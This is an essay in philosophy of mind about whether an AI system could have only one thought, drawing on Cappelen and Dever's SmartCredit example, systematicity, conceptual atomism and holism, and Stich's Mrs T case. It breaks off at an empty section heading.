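# Can a System Have Only One Thought? Compositionality, Systematicity and Concept Possession in AI

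## What it would mean to have only one thought

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2021) ask whether a system could think exactly one thought, or whether the ability to think one thought requires the ability to think others. Their running example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that produces a credit score from a bank customer's data. If its output "550" means that a customer called Lucie has a credit score of 550, does the network also understand credit, worthiness, the rule that combines them, money and borrowing?

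Versions of the question are much older than credit-scoring networks. Philosophers of mind and language have long disagreed about which mental abilities must occur together, and cognitive scientists have turned some of those disagreements into claims about how brains and computers work. Readers need a few terms to follow the argument.

### Thoughts, contents and concepts

In this report, a thought is a representation that can be true or false. "Lucie's credit score is 550" expresses a thought, but "Lucie" does not, because a name alone can't be true or false. The content of a thought is how it represents the world to be, which one can usually treat as the condition the world must meet for the thought to be true. A concept is a reusable part of thoughts. For example, CREDIT (capitals mark concepts) contributes the same content to the thought that credit is cheap as to the thought that Lucie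 needs credit.

People can take different attitudes to the same content. Mary can believe that there is orange juice in the refrigerator, hope that there is, or intend to make it true by going shopping. In the 1970s the philosopher Jerry Fodor revived an old proposal that people think in a mental language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains that, in his version, believing something means having a mental representation with that content in a certain role, where it is used in inferences and combines with desires to produce action. Desiring the same thing means having the same representation in another role. Writers in this tradition call these roles the "belief box" and the "desire box". Many philosophers reject this picture, but it distinguishes the representation from what a mind does with it.

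Most people believe that there are no elephants on Jupiter, though they have never considered the matter. "Only one thought" must therefore mean that the system is *able* to have only one, whatever is going on in it at the moment. A system can also behave as though it had a thought that no part of it encodes. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the example of a chess software designer who said of a rival program that it "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description predicted the program's play quite well, yet no part of the program encoded that advice. Fodor answered that a system can follow a rule without representing it anywhere. So SmartCredit might conform to a rule for joining CREDIT and WORTHINESS without having any thought about the rule, and someone who asks whether it "grasps" the rule should say whether they mean conforming to it or having a thought about it.

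### When a state represents something

Many states inside a system correlate with things outside it without being about them. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report that naturalistic theories of content have converged on two conditions for a state to be about something. The state must carry information about the thing, which means that the thing reliably causes the state. The system must also use that information, so that altering the state would alter the behaviour in a way that makes sense given what the state is about. If passing flies set off a neural state in a frog, and that state sets off a snap of the tongue, the state meets both conditions.

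If bees sometimes trigger the frog's state too, and the state represents whatever causes it, then its content is FLY-OR-BEE, and a frog that snaps at a bee has made no mistake. That can't be right, because a state that could never be wrong would merely be an effect of its causes, like a bruise. The usual solution appeals to function. Evolution selected the frog's state because it helped frogs catch flies, so the state is supposed to respond to flies, and it is in error when a bee triggers it. Learning can also select states in this way, which matters for neural networks, and the designers' intentions may also give some artefacts a function.

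Researchers can check much of this in a language model. For example, a sentence that opens with "The keys to the cabinet" needs "are", not "is". To test for information, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect from the model's internal activations whether the subject is singular or plural. To test for use, they remove or corrupt that information and see whether the model starts to pick the wrong verb. They can also examine cases where the model gives a singular subject a plural verb, checking whether the probe classifies the subject as plural at that moment and whether correcting the activation corrects the verb. If both are true, Millière and Buckner count this as evidence, though not proof, that the model misrepresented the subject. They add that the tests alone don't make a state a representation, because one still needs a theory of what the state is *for*.

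None of these conditions requires a second representation, so a frog whose only representation came from a fly detector could satisfy all of them. If having one thought does require having others, that must be because of what distinguishes a thought from a detector state. The two main candidates are the structure of thoughts and the nature of concepts.

### Structure

A system of representations is compositional when the contents of the parts and the way they combine determine the content of the whole. "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" contain the same words but differ in meaning because the words are arranged differently. Idioms are the exception, since knowing what "kick" and "bucket" mean does little to help someone understand "the man kicked the bucket".

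Productivity and systematicity often accompany compositionality. A productive system can form indefinitely many representations from finite means. English speakers, for example, can keep extending the sentence "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat". If a system is systematic, its ability to have some thoughts comes with the ability to have others made of the same parts, so anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, a 1988 paper that still frames the debate over neural networks, Fodor and Pylyshyn prefer to argue from systematicity because it doesn't require assuming that human abilities are in any sense infinite.

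In a toy grammar, every sentence consists of a name, a verb and a name. With the names "John" and "the girl" and the verb "loves", the grammar yields four sentences, and in general *n* names and *k* verbs yield *k* × *n*². The grammar is systematic but not productive, because it yields only finitely many sentences. Without "the girl", it yields only 1 × 1² = 1 sentence, "John loves John". It still has parts and a rule for combining them, and it still yields every sentence they allow.

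Fodor and Pylyshyn also warn against inferring a state's structure from its content. The thought that *P* and *Q* has a complex content, but the state that carries it need not have separate parts for *P* and *Q*. A single dashboard light could mean that the engine is hot and the oil is low. Structure also need not resemble that of a sentence. What a map represents depends on its parts and their arrangement, although maps have no obvious equivalent of "not" or "or".

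### How concepts depend on one another

Atomists hold that a thinker can have a concept such as CREDIT without having any other concept in particular. On Fodor's version, a mind has HORSE if it has a symbol that stands in the right causal relation to horses, whatever else the mind contains. Molecularists hold that having some concepts requires having a limited set of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) gives the example of "kill", which may depend on "cause" and "die". Block's *Holism, Mental and Semantic* offers "chase", which a molecularist might explain as "try to catch". Holists think that every concept depends on all, or nearly all, of the others. On their view, inferences lead from "squirrel" to "animal", then to "koala" and "Australia", and a change in the meaning of one word changes the meaning of the rest.

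Much of this dispute is about a short argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Its first premise is that some of the inferences people draw with a word are part of the word's meaning. Its second is that if some are, all are. It follows that all of them are. Atomists reject the first premise and molecularists the second. Molecularists must then draw a principled line between inferences that make up a meaning and inferences that are merely good, and philosophers have disagreed about whether anyone can do this since W. V. Quine attacked that kind of line in 1951. Atomists have to explain the frog's mistake about the bee without help from any other concept, and according to the encyclopedia, no causal theory has yet done so convincingly. Holists accept the conclusion, so they must explain how two people who differ over a single belief can mean the same thing by anything they say.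 *Atomism Pluralism and Conceptual Content* (2020) describes atomism as a basically defensive position, supported by its rivals' problems.

Having a concept might require having other concepts without requiring any particular one, just as a card game may need other players without needing any given person. Fodor's atomism, at least as Bilgrami (1998) presents it in *Reference and Naturalism*, makes the stronger claim that no other concepts are needed, so a subject could have a single belief-content and no others. Kuczynski, in *Conceptual Atomism and the Computational Theory of Mind*, infers that a creature with no other concepts could grasp justice, or the number seven, and finds this radically counterintuitive. An atomist can make it less so by distinguishing what fixes a concept's content from what it takes to acquire the concept. Perhaps only a creature that can make inferences could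 learn to respond selectively to justice, even if the content of JUSTICE depends on no other concept.

Bilgrami's subject with a single belief-content is the extreme case of a "punctate mind". Fodor and Pylyshyn use the phrase for a milder case, a mind with many unconnected thoughts, such as one that can think "seventy-four unrelated thoughts". The two cases need separate treatment because a mind that ran on the "John loves John" grammar would have only one thought and would not violate systematicity.

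### Four claims about what comes with a thought

When someone says that a system can't have just one thought, they may have any of four claims in mind.

1. Recombination: the system can also have other thoughts made from the same parts. If it can think that Lucie's score is 550, it can think that Tom's is. Gareth Evans's Generality Constraint is the best-known version.
2. Structure: the system has the parts themselves, and a way of combining them.
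3. Neighbours: the system has concepts that belong with the ones in the thought, as MONEY belongs with CREDIT.
4. Attitudes: the system has other kinds of mental state, such as beliefs and intentions.

These are easy to confuse because an adult human satisfies all four, but simpler systems may not. The "John loves John" grammar has structure but nothing to recombine. A system could also produce every recombination without having structure. Fodor and Pylyshyn imagine someone who learns English from an enormous phrase book, and who can say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but has no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. If the book also included that sentence and every other rearrangement, the learner could produce all the sentences that recombination requires, but would have memorised each one whole, with no parts or rule behind it. An observer who heard only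 the sentences could not distinguish this learner from someone who built them from parts.

Being able to recombine concepts also does not settle which related concepts a system must have. Fodor and Pylyshyn say explicitly that systematicity is a property of syntax, not vocabulary, so someone can learn what "cat" refers to without knowing what "deciduous conifer" refers to. Those concepts are only remotely related, but a program could also lack a closely related one. It could recombine freely, attaching any score to any customer's name, without representing money at all. Atomists and molecularists disagree about whether its scores would then still be about *credit*.

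As for attitudes, McGinn's *Fodor on Concept Possession* describes a convinced sceptic who thinks about all sorts of things but cannot form a belief about any of them. Such a person could still have fully structured thoughts, recombine their parts freely, and possess all the neighbouring concepts. Conversely, an animal might have only one representation, that there is food here, but have both of Fodor's boxes, one for beliefs and one for desires. It could believe that there is food here, or want there to be, but it could not believe or want anything else.

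### Three strengths

The four claims are the standard for judging the eight cases that follow, which range from the bank's software to honeybees and language models. Each claim can hold at three strengths, and evidence that refutes a claim at one strength may not count against it at another.

The strongest version of the claim that thought must be systematic covers every possible thinker, so one conceivable exception would refute it, even if nobody ever built or found one. The philosopher Andy Clark held this view. Martínez-Manrique reports in *Systematicity and Conceptual Pluralism* that Clark did not deny that an organism could have isolated inner states, only that such states would count as thoughts. This risks making the claim true by definition. If a state counts as a thought only when the system has other thoughts, no system can have just one. The interesting question is then what the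 lone state is instead, and whether it can still be right or wrong.

A claim can also hold by law or by design for one kind of mind, and Fodor and Pylyshyn meant systematicity this way. They called it an empirical question whether some animals can represent a square as larger than a triangle but not the triangle as larger than the square, and they were "prepared to bet" that animals are not often like that. So Fodor could say both that a subject with one belief-content is possible and that a psychology with room for punctate minds would be badly wrong. His atomism concerns what content requires, while his claim about psychology concerns how actual minds work. An isolated exception in a different kind of mind proves little against a claim of this strength. Producing one network that behaves systematically is not enough to support it either, since a network can do so by luck of training. The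 philosopher Kenneth Aizawa described the demand as one for an explanation in which the principles on which the system works make it systematic.

The weakest reading treats one ability as a reliable guide to another. It allows rare exceptions, and the usual difficulty is that a test may not measure the ability it is meant to measure. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from animal psychology. An animal sees two red shapes and must choose the matching pair, either two blue shapes or one red and one blue. For years researchers took success as a sign that the animal grasped the relation *same*, but later experiments showed that some animals were responding to the amount of variety in the display. Failure can also mislead, since a young child may have an ability but be too distracted or bored to show it.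 A correct answer from a person usually supports many guesses about what else that person can think, because people are alike in so many other ways. Only further tests on frogs and neural networks can settle how far the same guesses hold for them.

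## A credit-scoring network that outputs one number

Lucie applies to her bank for a mortgage, and the bank refuses because SmartCredit has given her a score of 550. Cappelen and Dever have her ask what "550" means, what makes it mean that, and what happened inside the program to produce that number for her. The bank can quickly answer the first question by saying that 550 is a poor credit score. The other two are harder, and answering one doesn't answer the other. A bank clerk may know that the number is about credit without knowing how the program calculated it, and an engineer could follow every step of the calculation and still be unable to say why the result is about credit.

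SmartCredit starts out as a general-purpose network, a large collection of simple units in layers. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes a number on to the next layer. At first the weights are arbitrary, and so is the network's final number. The trainers then feed in the records of past customers whom human assessors have already scored. After each batch, a procedure compares the network's numbers with the assessors' and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have brought them closer. Eventually the network comes close to the assessors' scores without anyone having written in a definition of credit, and the bank starts running it on people no assessor has seen, such as Lucie.

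The old records don't logically guarantee that the network will be right about her. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) explains that learning methods of this kind assume continuity, meaning that similar inputs will have similar labels. The third question also troubles real lenders. A white paper from SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt, describes models that often predict more accurately but whose internal logic is hard to reconstruct, so lenders struggle to explain why an applicant got a particular score.

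Cappelen and Dever mostly address the second question. Nikhil Mahant, reviewing the book for the *Philosophical Quarterly*, says it builds on the premise that the outputs of such systems seem to have the same contents as the corresponding human utterances. Cappelen and Dever try to explain how the outputs could have such contents. Convincing someone who doubts that "550" means anything will take a further argument.

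### How "550" could come to mean something

Many theories of meaning start from what a speaker intends, so they don't help if the speaker has no intentions. Cappelen and Dever instead take three externalist theories and remove whatever is peculiar to human beings. They use one for the predicate, one for the name, and one for whatever joins the two.

Cappelen and Dever discuss the predicate first, in their fifth chapter. The philosopher Saul Kripke proposed that a name refers to a person because of a chain of uses leading back to the occasion when someone gave her the name. A later speaker can refer to her even if most of what he believes about her is false. For SmartCredit, training plays the role of this chain. For simplicity, Cappelen and Dever replace the numerical scores with two hand-coded labels, "high risk" and "low risk". The people who coded the labels meant high risk by one of them,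 and training tied an output of the network to that label, so the output inherits the label's content. In one variant, the labels come from records of who defaulted.

What the network's output means depends partly on its training data. Suppose it was trained on the scores of assessors who unfairly marked down everyone from one part of town, and it learned to do the same. Its output for an applicant from there is correct if it means that an assessor would have given this score, but wrong if it means that the applicant is a poor credit risk. An externalist has grounds for preferring the second reading, because an assessor who marks someone down unfairly is still making a claim about credit-worthiness, and the network's output inherits the content of that claim even when the claim is false. Default records don't contain anyone's claim about credit-worthiness. A careful borrower may default because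 her employer went bankrupt, and a reckless one may repay through luck. The case for attributing a concept to a network trained on those records is therefore stronger for WILL DEFAULT than for CREDIT-WORTHY.

Next, something has to make the score a score *for Lucie*. In their sixth chapter, Cappelen and Dever treat her application file as a name. They draw on a theory that people keep a mental file on each acquaintance, and that each file is about whoever supplies the information in it, even if the information is wrong. If a clerk copies Tom's debts into Lucie's file by mistake, the file is still about Lucie, and the resulting score is a false claim about her, even if it happens to fit Tom. Cappelen and Dever write at one point of input arriving "in the training stage", but that can't give Lucie's file its reference, because she applied after training ended. The file must refer to her through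 the link her application created.

A name next to a predicate is only a list, and "Lucie, 550" could be a line in a lottery draw. To attribute the score to Lucie, the network must do something that counts as predication, which Cappelen and Dever explain in terms of function in the seventh chapter. Just as evolution gave the frog's fly detector its function, SmartCredit's designers, its training and the bank's continued use of it could all give its output the function of attributing a score to the applicant whose file was entered.

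### Why one content is cheap

Cappelen and Dever's three accounts require only that the output have a history tying it to people's labels, that the file have a source, and that the two together have a function. They don't require a second output or an internal state that represents money or borrowing. Cappelen and Dever discuss systems of "limited range", and their accounts would not exclude a system with a range of one.

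We still need to explain why SmartCredit's outputs have the content they do. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, imagine a man, Alex, who insists that his pet rock is saying that it's snowing. When a friend objects that the rock has no beliefs, takes part in no conventions and belongs to no chain of uses, Alex replies that rocks get their meanings differently, from the positions of their quartz crystals. The reply fails because the arrangement of crystals is the wrong sort of thing to explain why the rock should mean that it is snowing rather than, say, raining. SmartCredit's history is the right sort of thing, because the trainers gave it different labels for different kinds of customer, and those differences can explain why one output means high risk and another means low.

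Externalism implies that a system's content reveals little about the rest of the system. The philosopher Donald Davidson described Swampman, a creature physically indistinguishable from an ordinary person but without any of that person's history. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) explains that, on the classical version of the function-based theory, Swampman lacks what fixes content. Suppose an engineer fills a blank network with random weights that happen to match SmartCredit's exactly. This second network would agree with SmartCredit about every applicant, yet on a strict externalist view its "550" would mean nothing, at least until a bank started using it. The two networks are alike inside, so the second can do whatever SmartCredit can do with CREDIT or MONEY. Having the content therefore neither guarantees any particular internal ability nor is necessary for one.

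A rival view holds that relations inside a network fix its contents, so its history matters less. If that is right, it should be possible to read off those contents without knowing how anyone trained the network. *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (2025) describes experiments on a network trained to recognise handwritten digits. The experimenters scramble its neurons and try to recover, from the pattern of connections alone, which digit each output neuron represents. A digit classifier has ten outputs, each of which can differ from the other nine in its own way, but SmartCredit's single output can be compared only with the inputs that feed it. This gives anyone who thinks internal relations fix content, but not an externalist, a reason to doubt that such a small system could mean anything as specific as credit-worthiness.

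### A scorer with three inputs

It is easier to count what such a system can represent using an invented scorer that is much simpler than SmartCredit. The scorer takes an applicant's yearly income, her debts, and the number of payments she has missed. Every applicant starts with 500 points. Each $200 of income adds a point, each $100 of debt removes one, and each missed payment removes 50. The scorer rounds the total to a whole number and keeps it from going below 1 or above 1,000.

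| | Income | Debts | Missed payments | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucie | $40,000 | $5,000 | 2 | 500 + 200 − 50 − 100 | 550 |
| Tom | $30,000 | $4,000 | 0 | 500 + 150 − 40 − 0 | 610 |

Lucie could get any score from 1 to 1,000 if the figures in her file were different, and so could Tom. If the outputs have content at all, the scorer can produce 2 × 1,000 = 2,000 different representations, and each new applicant adds another 1,000. Neither the scorer nor SmartCredit is anything like a one-thought system. To reduce the scorer to one thought, the bank would have to connect it permanently to Lucie's file and replace the number with a lamp that lights up when she is a bad risk. Even then, the system would have two thoughts if the staff could rely on the unlit lamp to mean that she is a good risk.

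The scorer can attribute only one kind of property to Lucie, a position on a single scale. It can't output that she is honest or tall, or even that she earns $40,000, although that figure is one of its inputs.

This fails half of Evans's Generality Constraint only if the scorer has some predicate besides its score. The constraint covers only concepts that a thinker already has, so a system with no other predicate would pass the second half by default. The verdict therefore depends on whether the scorer's inputs count as concepts. The number in the income slot carries information about Lucie's income, the scorer uses it, and it can be wrong, as when a clerk leaves off a zero. That is a fair case for saying the number represents her income. If it also counts as a concept of income, the scorer fails the constraint, because it can't use that concept in its output in place of the score.

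On Cappelen and Dever's account, the applicant's file holds many properties, but it seems too generous to count each entry as a small thought, such as that Lucie earns $40,000. The scorer would then have four predicates, and it would pass both halves because it can take in any income for either applicant. But the clerk attributes the income to Lucie, while the scorer only turns the figure into points. If function decides what counts as predication, supplying an input to a calculation is a different function from delivering a verdict. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* takes the stricter view of classifiers of this general type, on which the output neurons represent predicates and the input neurons represent their arguments. Lucie's three figures then function as a name, and only the score is a predicate.

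They would make an unusual name, because if Tom had the same income, debts and missed payments as Lucie, the scorer would go through the same states for both. Only the origin of each file would make one result about her and the other about him. So the structure that an externalist finds in "Lucie's score is 550" is partly in the bank's filing system. A critic could fairly object that the scorer itself lacks the parts of the thought. A defender could answer that the word "she" also refers to different women on different occasions without changing its form.

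### Looking for credit and worthiness

The scorer's arithmetic is short enough to inspect for anything that stands for credit, for worthiness, or for a rule that combines them. It adds a starting value and a term for each of three inputs. This addition combines points for income with points for debt, not a representation of credit with one of worthiness.

Deleting the debt term suggests that it doesn't stand for credit, even though debts are credit that other lenders have given. Without it, Lucie's score rises from 550 to 600, but the 600 is still an estimate of her credit-worthiness, made with less information. If the debt term had contributed CREDIT and the term for missed payments had contributed WORTHINESS, removing the debt term ought to have left a verdict about some other kind of worthiness, or no complete verdict at all.

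A real network has thousands or millions of units between input and output, and one of them might represent credit or worthiness separately. Researchers would look for it much as they look for singular and plural in a language model, by altering activity inside the network and watching the output. David Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this as a common way of interpreting networks. But SmartCredit has only one output, a score that always combines credit with worthiness. Changing a unit could raise the score, lower it or leave it the same, and none of those results could show which half of "credit-worthy" the unit represented.

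The bank could make the question testable by adding outputs. Suppose, again hypothetically, that it also trained the network to estimate the largest loan an applicant could manage and how good a tenant she would be. If altering one group of units changed the credit score and the loan estimate but not the tenancy estimate, that group would be a candidate for CREDIT. A group that affected the credit score and the tenancy estimate but not the loan estimate would be a candidate for WORTHINESS. The second group might simply be responding to missed payments, which matter to landlords as well as banks, so the researchers would have to vary the evidence of worthiness and check that the group still responded. To test for a combining rule, they could see whether the network could use parts it had already learned to estimate the highest rent an applicant could manage, without being trained on that question.

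The parts of an output's label don't show which concepts the network has. When Cappelen and Dever move from credit scores to "high risk", the corresponding question becomes whether the system grasps height and risk. A German bank might call creditworthiness *Bonität*, a word that doesn't divide into credit and worthiness. A bank could switch from one label to the other without changing anything in the network.

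### When the bank changes the training

In their last chapter, Cappelen and Dever tell a story that makes it harder to say what content the network's output has. The bank first trains the network to predict which borrowers will default. Because some defaults cost more than others, the bank then trains it to pick out the costly ones. Later still, the bank trains it with the bank's overall health as the goal.

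An invented example shows how much these goals differ. Suppose Lucie has a 10 per cent chance of defaulting on a loan, which would cost the bank $50,000, and Tom has a 30 per cent chance of defaulting on one that would cost it $2,000. A network trained on defaults should rate Lucie as the better risk. Once it is trained on expected cost, it should rate Tom as better, because his loan has an expected loss of $600 and hers has one of $5,000. At the third stage, it might turn down an applicant who is certain to repay because the bank already has too many mortgages in her town. The screen could still display the same kind of number at every stage, and the staff could still call it a credit score.

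If a bank retrains its credit-scoring network for a different purpose, it is unclear whether the outputs are still about credit-worthiness. If the first training fixed their content, they are, and a great many of the later ones are false, which is a strange thing to say about a network doing exactly what its owners now want. If the latest training fixes the content, the meaning has shifted, perhaps without anyone at the bank noticing. Human words can shift in this way too. Evans pointed out that "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland and came to name the island through a misunderstanding, although the speakers who passed it on meant to use it as others did. The second answer seems better for the network, because function helps to explain predication on Cappelen and Dever's account, and the network's function has changed. But externalists then have to say how much retraining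 it takes to change the meaning, and it is hard to see a principled place to draw the line.

There may also be no English phrase that fits the result. Cappelen and Dever (2024) argue that a system may sort things into a category for which people have no words, and the later SmartCredit is a plausible example. The bank could coin a word, "gloobish" in their example, and define it as having whatever feature the system picks out. They consider this inadequate for most purposes, since the staff would learn no more from "Lucie is gloobish" than from seeing the light flash.

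The story matters for the one-thought question because the concepts related to the output's content change between stages. CREDIT-WORTHY is related to borrowing and repaying, whereas GOOD FOR THE BANK is related to profits, reserves and the state of the housing market. Yet the network might go through all three stages with the same inputs, layers and single output, and only its weights would change. If having a content required having the related concepts, the network should have had to acquire something to do with reserves at the third stage, but on the externalist account it needed only new training data.

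### Alfred's objection

Throughout the book, Cappelen and Dever argue with a character called Alfred, who thinks programmers can do without all this. In his view, only people mean anything. The number SmartCredit displays is evidence about Lucie, and the bank's staff use it to form the belief that she is a poor risk. Similarly, a forester can learn a tree's age from its rings without the rings referring to it. If Alfred is right, SmartCredit has no thoughts, and the question of whether it could have only one doesn't arise.

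Cappelen and Dever's answer starts from why people use such systems. They think that handing a decision over to a system presupposes that it can track features people care about, and that if it shares people's concepts, this helps justify relying on it. In the later paper they add that a credit system must have *our* contents to do its job, because the bank wants it to answer a question the bank has already framed in its own terms.

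Alfred can accept much of this, because tree rings track age and a forester may rely on them. He has more trouble with the retrained network. Suppose the staff read "550" as a measure of Lucie's honesty with money, when for the past year it has reflected the bank's exposure to the housing market. They have misread it, which would be impossible if the number meant whatever its users took it to mean. Alfred's best reply is that they have mistaken evidence of one thing for evidence of another, as people also do with tree rings.

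His argument is weaker if it relies only on the fact that the staff can treat the output as evidence. They could treat a human loan officer the same way, noting that customers she calls a "poor risk" usually default and ignoring what she means. That would not show that she means nothing. So being able to take Alfred's attitude to SmartCredit doesn't settle the matter. The case for going further has to come from what the system does, and SmartCredit does very little. Cappelen and Dever themselves wrote in 2024 that familiar AI systems have nothing like desires, and "states only analogically like beliefs", although by 2025 they were making much larger claims for chatbots.

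As a compromise, we could say that the displayed number has content, which it gets from the people who trained and installed the system, roughly as a road sign gets its meaning from drivers and officials. A single sign can mean "stop" in a country with no other signs because those people supply everything else that its meaning requires, but nobody would credit the sign with a thought.

### The promised return

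Cappelen and Dever raise the one-thought question early in the book and say they will come back to it. The final chapter covers retraining and Alfred's objection but never returns to the question. The book also doesn't mention the Generality Constraint, which is where most philosophers would begin.

If they are right about training and function, a system can produce an output about credit-worthiness without having any state for money, borrowing or worth, so having that content doesn't by itself require having related ones. Their theory doesn't settle whether the system has CREDIT as a part it could use elsewhere, because a network with such a part and a network without one could have the same history. Lucie's third question needs a different kind of answer, since knowing where the meaning of "550" comes from won't explain why she didn't get 600.

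A molecularist can still deny that such an output was ever about *credit*, whatever the trainers intended. SmartCredit is a poor case for settling the dispute because the people who chose its labels and read its results already have all the related concepts. A better test would be a thinker who uses a word independently but has lost the related concepts.

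## A woman who said McKinley was assassinated but did not know if he was dead

When Stephen Stich was a child, his family employed a woman he calls Mrs T. She had been young and keenly interested in politics when an assassin killed President William McKinley in 1901, and in her sixties she still talked about the killing and its effect on the politics of the day. In *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, a chapter of his book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983), Stich describes what happened to her memory after that.

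She first forgot recent events, such as who had won a Senate race she had been following and where she had left her knitting. Later she forgot how the Senate differs from the House of Representatives, and later still what a president does and who George Washington was. Her reasoning seemed as sharp as ever. Some weeks before she died, someone asked her what had happened to McKinley, and she replied that he was assassinated. She remained sure of this, though she didn't remember whether he was alive or dead and couldn't say what an assassination was, whether it kills the victim, what dying is, or even whether she had died herself.

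Stich presents the conversation as approximate, and he simplifies the illness. He supposes that it erased her beliefs but left her other abilities intact, as though her mind were a screen covered in sentences and the disease had wiped away all but a few, including "McKinley was assassinated". When Stich asks people whether she still believed that McKinley was assassinated, nearly all of them say no.

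People's answer is awkward for theories that identify a belief by its causal powers, meaning what it would lead to in combination with other beliefs. The sentence she still had kept its causal powers, because if someone could have written "Anyone who has been assassinated is dead" back onto the screen, she would have concluded that McKinley was dead. On such a theory, she never stopped believing that he was assassinated. Stich was arguing against those theories, not about concepts. Still, one obvious explanation of people's answer is that she no longer had ASSASSINATION because she had lost DEATH, which would support the claim that some concepts require related ones.

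### When she stopped believing it

Nobody would say that Mrs T stopped believing McKinley was assassinated when she lost her memory of knitting. Forgetting what presidents do is a harder case, because an assassination is the murder of someone important, usually for political reasons. By then she may have known that somebody killed McKinley without knowing what made it more than an ordinary murder, and it seems about right to say that she half believed he was assassinated. Stich got similar answers when he imagined future scientists whose beliefs about hydrogen differ radically from ours, and asked whether they would share our belief that the airship Hindenburg exploded because it was full of hydrogen. People tend to say yes and no. If belief can fade like this, Mrs T didn't stop believing on any particular day, though most people think she had stopped by the time she had no idea what death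 was.

Stich warns that such verdicts depend on how one frames the question. If a doctor asked what Mrs T still remembered about McKinley, many people would say "that he was assassinated" and see nothing wrong with their answer.

Mrs T once had the concepts she now lacks, unlike Paul, another of Stich's characters, who never had the concepts in the sentence he repeats. A single sentence from the physics of the far future, roughly that hydrogen atoms are a kind of flower, somehow gets into Paul's head, and he sometimes says it aloud. Stich thinks that by common sense this would hardly count as a belief. An externalist can treat the two cases differently, because Mrs T's word "assassinated" is connected to real assassinations by decades of ordinary use, and Paul's sentence has no such history. But if by common sense neither of them has a belief, then the right history isn't enough for a belief,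 even though it was enough to give SmartCredit's output a content.

Atomists can explain Mrs T's case in another way. On Fodor's view, whether she has the concept depends on whether something in her mind still responds to assassinations. People normally rely on knowledge of death, weapons and public figures to recognise one. Without that knowledge, Mrs T would probably not have thought of the word if she had seen a shooting, and her symbol would have lost its connection to assassinations. On this account, her other concepts had maintained that connection without being part of the symbol's content. Her case fits both explanations, because she lost her knowledge of death and her ability to recognise assassinations together.

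### Why one concept might need others

Wilfrid Sellars, in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), tells of a tie seller called John whose shop has just installed electric lighting. John calls a tie green, and a neighbour takes it outside, where it turns out to be blue. John learns to say that ties *look* green under the lamps, and to check them in daylight before saying what colour they are. Sellars's argument, in outline, is this:

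1. Having the concept GREEN involves being able to tell by looking that something is green.
2. To tell by looking, one must know which conditions are good for looking, such as daylight.
3. Nobody can know that without concepts of lighting, of physical objects and of the other colours a thing might merely appear to have.
4. So nobody has GREEN without a whole battery of other concepts.

This makes it puzzling how anyone gets a first concept. Sellars answered that children pick up habits of response one at a time, and that these amount to concepts only once enough of them are in place. Mrs T went through this process in reverse. The premise about conditions is the easiest to doubt. A four-year-old who has never seen a tie under a bad lamp can sort green things from blue ones well in daylight. Perhaps the conditions have to be good, but she doesn't have to know that they are.

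Robert Brandom, who developed Sellars's ideas in *Making It Explicit* (1994), imagines a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as a person, but iron reliably rusts in the damp, and nobody thinks iron has a concept of damp. The parrot doesn't grasp what follows from its remark. It doesn't conclude that the thing is coloured, or take the remark back on learning that the thing is green. Brandom argues that applying a concept means making a claim that can serve as a reason and may itself need one, and that the reasons for or against a claim must come from claims with other contents. He concludes that a creature can't have one concept unless it has many.

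Mrs T resembles the parrot in that she could infer nothing from McKinley's assassination. Unlike the parrot, she told her questioner that she used to know all that, so she still took her remark to have consequences, even if she could no longer draw them. Brandom's premises also don't settle how many concepts are enough. A creature that could say only "red" and "green", and took each to rule out the other, would partly meet the requirements for having concepts with just two.

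Davidson's argument is about a dog. In a story by the philosopher Norman Malcolm, the dog chases a cat towards an oak, the cat swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple, and the dog, which has missed this, stands barking up at the oak. Malcolm thought it natural to say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. Davidson, in *Rational Animals* (1982), wonders whether the dog would then also think that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, if that is what the oak is. He argues roughly as follows:

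1. A belief is about a tree only if the believer has many other beliefs about trees, for instance that they grow, need water and can burn.
2. Only speech could give us good grounds for attributing such general beliefs.
3. Dogs don't speak.
4. So we have no good grounds for saying that the dog believes anything about a tree.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds*, David Armstrong thought that people who describe a dog in this way use their own words to pick out the cat and the tree, not to say how the dog thinks of them. This solves the puzzle about the oldest tree, but it doesn't answer Davidson's premise about general beliefs. He holds that without such beliefs, we can't say that the dog's belief is about a cat rather than, for example, the surface of a cat.

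Davidson (2004) explains in *Problems of Rationality* that the same holds for people. Anyone who wonders whether she is seeing a black snake must have very many beliefs about snakes, such as that they are animals, have no feet and are smaller than mountains, but no particular belief is required. Davidson also denies that telling things apart is enough to have a concept, since sunflowers would then have the concepts of day and night. He attributes concepts only to creatures that can make mistakes from their own point of view. An earthworm that eats poison has made no mistake in this sense. Presumably the frog that snaps at a bee hasn't either, although function-based theories count it as misrepresenting the bee.

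Davidson compares giving a sentence a meaning to giving an object a weight, and nobody can assign a weight to an object in isolation. The comparison may work against him. We need other objects to *measure* a stone's mass, but the stone has that mass even if there is nothing to compare it with. Similarly, an observer might need evidence of many beliefs before crediting a dog with one, even if the dog could have that belief without the others. Davidson would have rejected this distinction, because he thought a fully informed interpreter could find out everything there is to what someone means. For anyone who disagrees with him about that, his argument is more about what it takes to attribute a belief than what it takes to have one.

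### From some inferences to all of them

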